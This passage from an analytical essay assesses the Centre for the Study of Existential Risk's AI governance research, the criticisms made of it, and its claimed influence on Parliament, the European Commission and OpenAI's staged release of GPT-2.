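Buyers who can't get chips legally may smuggle them or rent them abroad, and a country under export controls has a strong reason to build its own industry. Successful controls also carry risks, because a government that monitors and allocates computing power could invade privacy, leak trade secrets or abuse its authority. Sastry and colleagues would therefore exempt ordinary computing. They estimate that AI chips for data centres made up about one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. A US rule of the time concerned training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which they said would cost at least $100 million. Their calculation is for a run the size of GPT-4's.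 At the same prices, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would cost about $500 million, which strengthens their point that such a rule would not affect students or small firms.

CSER's share of the authorship varies a great deal:

| Work | Subject | Authors | Authors listing CSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | Malicious use | 26 | 4 |
| Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018 | AI races | 2 | 1 |
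| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | Verifiable claims | 59 | 3 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024 | Intelligence Rising | 4 | 2 |
| Sastry and colleagues, 2024 | Computing power | 19 | 1 |

The numbers understate CSER's part in two reports. Avin came second in order of contribution on the malicious-use report, and he and Haydn Belfield were among five equal lead authors on the 2020 report. The numbers don't understate it much for the work on computing power, where Avin was sixteenth of nineteen authors and Belfield, one of the leading authors, was by then listed under CFI.

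### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* objects that people already suffering because of AI are overlooked once discussion turns to existential risk, while regulators draft rules for systems that do not exist. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) makes a similar complaint about priorities, citing the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, argues that visions of all-powerful machines encourage competition between nations, attract investment and let technology executives dominate the debate.

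Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had made a similar point about competition. Much of CSER's published work on AI also concerns near-term harms, including fraud, propaganda, bias and loss of privacy. The game Intelligence Rising is a better example for the critics. Players tended to worry about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms in the early turns, but later they usually turned to catastrophe. The facilitators thought this broadened players' views, though a critic could reasonably call it a distraction from these earlier concerns.

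In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix, of Eindhoven University of Technology, and Maas, of CSER, proposed a way for people concerned with AI's near-term harms and people concerned with its long-term risks to work together. They borrowed the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Independent audits are a good candidate, because someone worried about racist hiring software and someone worried about human extinction could both support them without agreeing on which problem is worse.

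*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) questions the division between near-term and long-term concerns, because people use "long-term" both for advanced future systems and for effects in the distant future. Today's systems can also have distant effects. Automated propaganda, for example, could gradually destroy trust in elections, and the damage might last for generations. Researchers who divide the subject into present harms and future machines can easily miss such cases.

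These replies work well for policies that serve both sides. They are less useful for deciding how to divide money and attention, since a funder who agrees with *Bridging the Gap* still has to choose how much to spend on the risks of hiring software and how much on those of superintelligence. The critics have not shown that money spent on one would otherwise have gone to the other, but the two probably do compete for ministers' limited time.

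### Does it help with alignment?

Other critics think CSER's AI work is not close enough to the problem of extinction. The founders' original argument implied that the main danger is a failure of technical alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. If so, a register of chips does not solve the main problem. This matters to donors choosing between research groups. From 2016 to 2021, Larks, a pseudonymous author on the Effective Altruism Forum, published annual reviews of AI safety organisations, including CSER, for such donors.

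The objection that CSER's AI papers contain little technical work on alignment is largely right as a description of the papers. The malicious-use report explicitly separates its subject from research on making AI do what its designers intend. The 2020 report recommends interpretability research but does none. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator rules on how safe an advanced system is, so the players can't discover a solution to alignment by playing. CSER's 2016 list of priorities included decision theory for advanced systems, which is closer to technical work, but its best-known papers are on other subjects.

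That is a criticism of CSER only if governance matters less than alignment or if others were already doing enough of it. A reliable method of alignment would be little use if companies in a hurry did not apply it, and checks on developers are meant to reveal whether they do. The games also suggest how states could go to war over an AI system that worked exactly as its makers intended. These are reasons to do both kinds of research, but they do not settle which should get the next grant. A donor who thinks nobody yet knows how to align a superhuman system could reasonably choose to fund a technical laboratory.

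CSER's choice of Amadae as director in 2025 suggests that it is moving further towards governance. She studies how people can keep control of catastrophic risks once they rely on AI, a problem that alignment alone would not solve. In a nuclear crisis, for example, officials might have only a few minutes to decide whether to believe an AI adviser, even if it faithfully pursued the goals they had given it.

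## Influence on governments, AI companies and other researchers

Every few years the UK's funding bodies grade university research through the Research Excellence Framework (REF). Universities submit case studies of their work's effects outside academia, and the grades affect how much public money they receive. For the 2021 REF, the University of Cambridge submitted *Existential Risk*, a case study that credits CSER with creating a parliamentary group on future generations, inspiring a campaign for a Future Generations Bill, and changing international norms on publishing AI research and assessing risks.

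Universities have a strong incentive to put such claims strongly because policy impact counts in the REF, as CSER reminded researchers in its own guide, *Pathways to linking science and policy in the field of global risk*. The University of Birmingham's *REF impact case studies* (2024) explains that the funding bodies do not publish scores for individual case studies, so outsiders do not know how the assessors rated Cambridge's. But Cambridge did have to list its evidence, much of it statements from people who had worked with CSER.

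| What Cambridge claims CSER did | Evidence listed | Does it come from those influenced? |
|---|---|---|
| Created the parliamentary group | Statement from the group's coordinator | Yes |
| Inspired the campaign and draft Bill | Statement from the group's co-chair | Yes |
| Influenced the Future of Life Institute | Statement from the institute's president | Yes |
| Influenced the European Commission's White Paper on AI | Copy of CSER's advice | No |
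| Inspired a report commissioned by the Finnish government | Statement from a professor at Tampere University | No |
| Led OpenAI to delay publishing some results | Statement from a programme lead at the Partnership on AI | No |

### The parliamentary group and the draft Bill

In a 2018 paper, Natalie Jones, a Cambridge doctoral student and CSER affiliate, and her co-authors recommended an all-party parliamentary group for future generations, who have no vote. All-party parliamentary groups are informal groups of MPs and peers who share an interest. They can hold meetings and publish reports, but have no formal power over legislation. CSER researchers, who had supervised the paper, then set up the group with politicians from several parties and ran its secretariat for a year.

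The group held five events in Parliament on technological risk. CSER researchers were among the speakers, and Simon Beard of CSER wrote the report on the events. In late 2019 the group opened an inquiry into long-term thinking in policy. The group's coordinator told Cambridge that it would not exist without CSER's research.

This claim is easy to believe, since CSER people proposed the group and built it. The group is good evidence that CSER could organise politicians, but weaker evidence that the government acted differently as a result. The effects Cambridge lists are modest. The group advised some civil servants, and speakers mentioned it in parliamentary debates. Tallinn gave money to both the group and CSER.

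Lord John Bird became the group's co-chair in February 2019 and visited CSER on 1 March to discuss his campaign for a Future Generations Bill. CSER researchers advised on the drafting, and the draft included some of the 2018 paper's recommendations. According to Cambridge, Bird confirmed that there would have been no campaign and no draft without the centre's work. His word deserves more weight than CSER's because he was giving up some of the credit for his own campaign. Still, Wales had passed a Well-being of Future Generations Act in 2015, which gave campaigners a model independent of the 2018 paper. Cambridge also did not claim that the centre's work had changed the law.

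### From the malicious-use report to GPT-2

The claim about OpenAI is harder to check. On 14 February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in plausible prose. OpenAI normally published its models, but it released only a much smaller version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. Cambridge told the REF that OpenAI had acted "in accordance with the CSER recommendation", referring to a recommendation in the malicious-use report of February 2018.

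In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis based partly on interviews with OpenAI staff, Shevlane points out that Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should withhold or delay some findings for security reasons, but did not recommend it. They wanted more research and debate on the question. The report was not CSER's alone. Some of its authors worked at OpenAI, where people were already thinking about the dangers of open publication, so OpenAI may have influenced the report as much as the report influenced OpenAI.

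Soon after the report came out, OpenAI adopted a charter saying it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". No other prominent AI laboratory was saying this publicly. OpenAI developed GPT-2 the same year, and employees tried it out as it improved. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered describing it to people as "deep fakes for text". Some of them told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, he used it in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was startled by how good the model had become.

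OpenAI was also watching a competitor, Google, whose researchers had described a related system in January 2019 and listed generating long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues expected Google to release its work in the usual way and wanted to shape the discussion first. They also saw some symbolic value in withholding GPT-2. Cameron thought it would be too late if the field waited until models were really dangerous before changing its habits.

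OpenAI could have had all these motives without the report, but Shevlane also thinks the report helped prepare the ground. The AI researcher Ian Goodfellow had written about "malicious use of AI" in 2016, and the report turned that phrase into a more concrete category of risk. A co-author who worked at OpenAI told Shevlane that it was easier to talk about publication norms than to do something about them.

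OpenAI did not credit CSER when it publicly explained its cautious release of GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post announcing the model, cites OpenAI's charter and the long debates over responsible publication in biotechnology and cybersecurity, but mentions neither CSER nor the malicious-use report. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2019), then OpenAI's policy director, told Congress that the company's own tests had raised concern. He said OpenAI was unsure how serious the threat was and had chosen caution partly to start a conversation about norms.

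The best evidence for a link is the career of Miles Brundage, the report's first author. He was still at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in April 2018, according to Y Combinator's *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018). Ten months later he co-wrote OpenAI's post with six others. In an interview on the day of the announcement, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, he said that researchers had withheld results before, but that OpenAI differed in openly giving misuse as its reason and trying to establish "an explicit norm".

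The report's ideas probably influenced the decision through Brundage and the OpenAI staff who had helped write it. CSER deserves some of the credit because Avin played a leading part in the report, but Brundage came from Oxford, and OpenAI had its own reasons for the decision. The phrase "in accordance with the CSER recommendation" is misleading because the report was a joint work and posed an open question rather than giving advice.

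The Partnership on AI's account, which Cambridge relies on, does not settle the matter. The partnership was well placed to see how the debate spread between companies, but less well placed to know why OpenAI had made its choice. It also had close ties to Cambridge, since CFI is a member and CSER researchers worked with it on publication norms after the GPT-2 decision.

### What became of staged release

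In May 2019 OpenAI began to describe its approach as "staged release". According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), it published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and studied the risks between stages. Outside partners helped, with researchers at Cornell University testing whether people believed the model's articles and a centre at the Middlebury Institute looking at how extremists might use it.

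The plan could work only if other laboratories did not release their own copies. A professor at New York University thought that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* says that by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. None of them had released a version as large as the full GPT-2, and two teams of outside developers had adopted staged release. OpenAI's timeline of the debate lists a working paper on release practices by researchers from Cambridge and the Thoughtful Technology Project. The paper appeared that summer, too late to have influenced the original decision.

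OpenAI published the full model in November and reported in its *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The Middlebury researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. But withholding the full model was achieving little, because people in the Cornell survey gave its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the next largest version, which was already public.

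It is unclear whether nine months of caution prevented any harm. It may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* suggests that the feared harms did not appear partly because similar models were already available. This explanation is puzzling, since criminals could have misused those models too.

The experiment influenced later discussion. In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI treated GPT-2 as a pilot for responsible publication and cited the malicious-use report in a footnote on misuse. It recommended that researchers describe the possible harms of their work and that conferences review risky papers separately. It also found that people in the field disagreed strongly about how to balance openness against harm, and that some did not consider the consequences of research their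 concern. Cambridge's claim that CSER had changed international norms was premature, because only one company had tried a new practice and a few had followed, while many researchers remained unconvinced.

Staged release also proved fragile. In 2022, before releasing its image generator, Stable Diffusion, the company Stability AI offered it through its own servers. Somebody leaked the model twelve days later. The Decoder reports that the industry mostly turned to guardrails instead of withholding models. Companies also let people use models without giving them a copy. The malicious-use report had raised this option, and *Structured access* (2022) describes it as still "in its infancy".

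In 2026, Anthropic at first withheld its Claude Mythos model from the public because it judged the model too dangerous. That June it released a model of the same class (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The initial decision resembled the withholding of GPT-2, but it would be a stretch to credit CSER, because AI companies had gained seven years of experience with misuse by then and Anthropic's staff could see for themselves what their model could do.

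### Advice to Parliament and the European Commission

CSER has also tried to influence governments by answering their requests for advice. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, five of its researchers, including Avin and Sundaram, sent evidence to a parliamentary inquiry into extreme risks. In *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, they urged the committee to break each danger into three parts: the vital system that might fail, the way the damage could spread round the world, and the reasons people might not stop it. A new disease, for example, becomes a global catastrophe only if it kills a large share of those infected, travels through transport networks and escapes early containment.

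They applied the same thinking to technology, arguing that officials should ask what a new system can do and whether competition makes its developers likely to release it before it is safe. They asked the government to invest in regulation, auditing and academic research that could hold developers to account, and to carry out regular, formal scans for emerging risks. They also wanted Britain to take an early lead in negotiating limits on military AI, especially where it might affect nuclear weapons, and drew here on Avin's work with Amadae, who later became CSER's director.

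Written evidence shows what CSER told Parliament, but not whether anyone acted on it, and other experts will have called for more foresight and regulation too. Showing an effect would require an official who remembered changing a decision because of CSER, or an unusual CSER proposal that later appeared in government policy.

Cambridge also claims a "significant influence" on the European Commission's White Paper on AI. CSER made two written submissions and held long discussions with the Commission's expert group, but here too, a copy of the advice proves only that CSER gave it. The evidence that officials read the malicious-use report is somewhat better. A House of Lords committee on AI cited it in a footnote, as did a group led by two US government departments.

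The report also led to a series of workshops on "epistemic security", which covered propaganda and information campaigns in an age of machine learning. CSER organised these with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a government agency. The laboratory had to commit staff time, which takes much more effort than adding a footnote and suggests real interest, although Cambridge names no defence policy that changed as a result.

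### Building a field

CSER began to influence other researchers eight months before its first postdoctoral researcher arrived, when it helped to organise a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The meeting led to an open letter supporting research on safe and beneficial AI, which CSER says thousands of "research leaders" backed. Young researchers could now point to a long list of respected colleagues who took the subject seriously, which was the kind of influence Price had wanted when he spoke of a "reputational counterweight".

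The Future of Life Institute led the conference, and CSER was one of its partners. The timing also makes CSER's contribution hard to isolate. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Shevlane calls a seminal text for people worried about advanced AI, had come out the year before. Many who signed the letter may have been responding to the book, to rapid progress in AI or to friends who had already signed.

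By the time of the REF submission, CSER had held two international conferences on catastrophic risk and more than 35 expert workshops, and had hosted over 60 visitors. It had also advised other organisations that work on extreme risks. Cambridge lists the Future of Life Institute first among those that CSER influenced, but Tallinn co-founded both organisations, so the institute's president was likely to write favourably about CSER. In 2019 the Global Challenges Foundation paid CSER for two reports on the causes and international governance of catastrophic risk, which is stronger evidence of respect than the president's letter.

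At CSER's anniversary panel in 2021, Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed to five papers in *Nature* group journals within a few months, and another CSER paper with more than 500 citations, as signs of success. Rees thought that academics and policymakers now saw the field as rigorous, and that Covid-19 had helped by showing people that a global disaster could happen. He is probably right about Covid, so some of the field's new standing would have come without CSER. No one can observe what would have happened without the centre, and the people best able to judge its influence are mostly its collaborators.

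### When researchers take their knowledge elsewhere

Brundage's move to OpenAI is also relevant to CSER's future, since some of its own researchers may prefer policy jobs to professorships. Those who leave can put ideas into practice much faster than a university can. Brundage had helped write a report in which holding back dangerous findings was discussed only as a possibility for laboratories. Within a year he was working at a company that was holding back such findings, and he had a part in announcing it.

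The public also lost an independent critic when Brundage joined OpenAI, because he was then explaining his employer's decision rather than judging it from outside. A researcher who hopes for a job at an AI company may also soften criticism long before applying, and outsiders would find that almost impossible to detect.

Departures also cause CSER practical problems. Its researchers spend years learning who matters in Whitehall and which companies will answer their questions, and a successor on a short grant has to relearn much of this. Many former researchers remain affiliates and can still write papers with CSER, but they work for other employers, so CSER cannot ask them to spend a month preparing evidence for Parliament.
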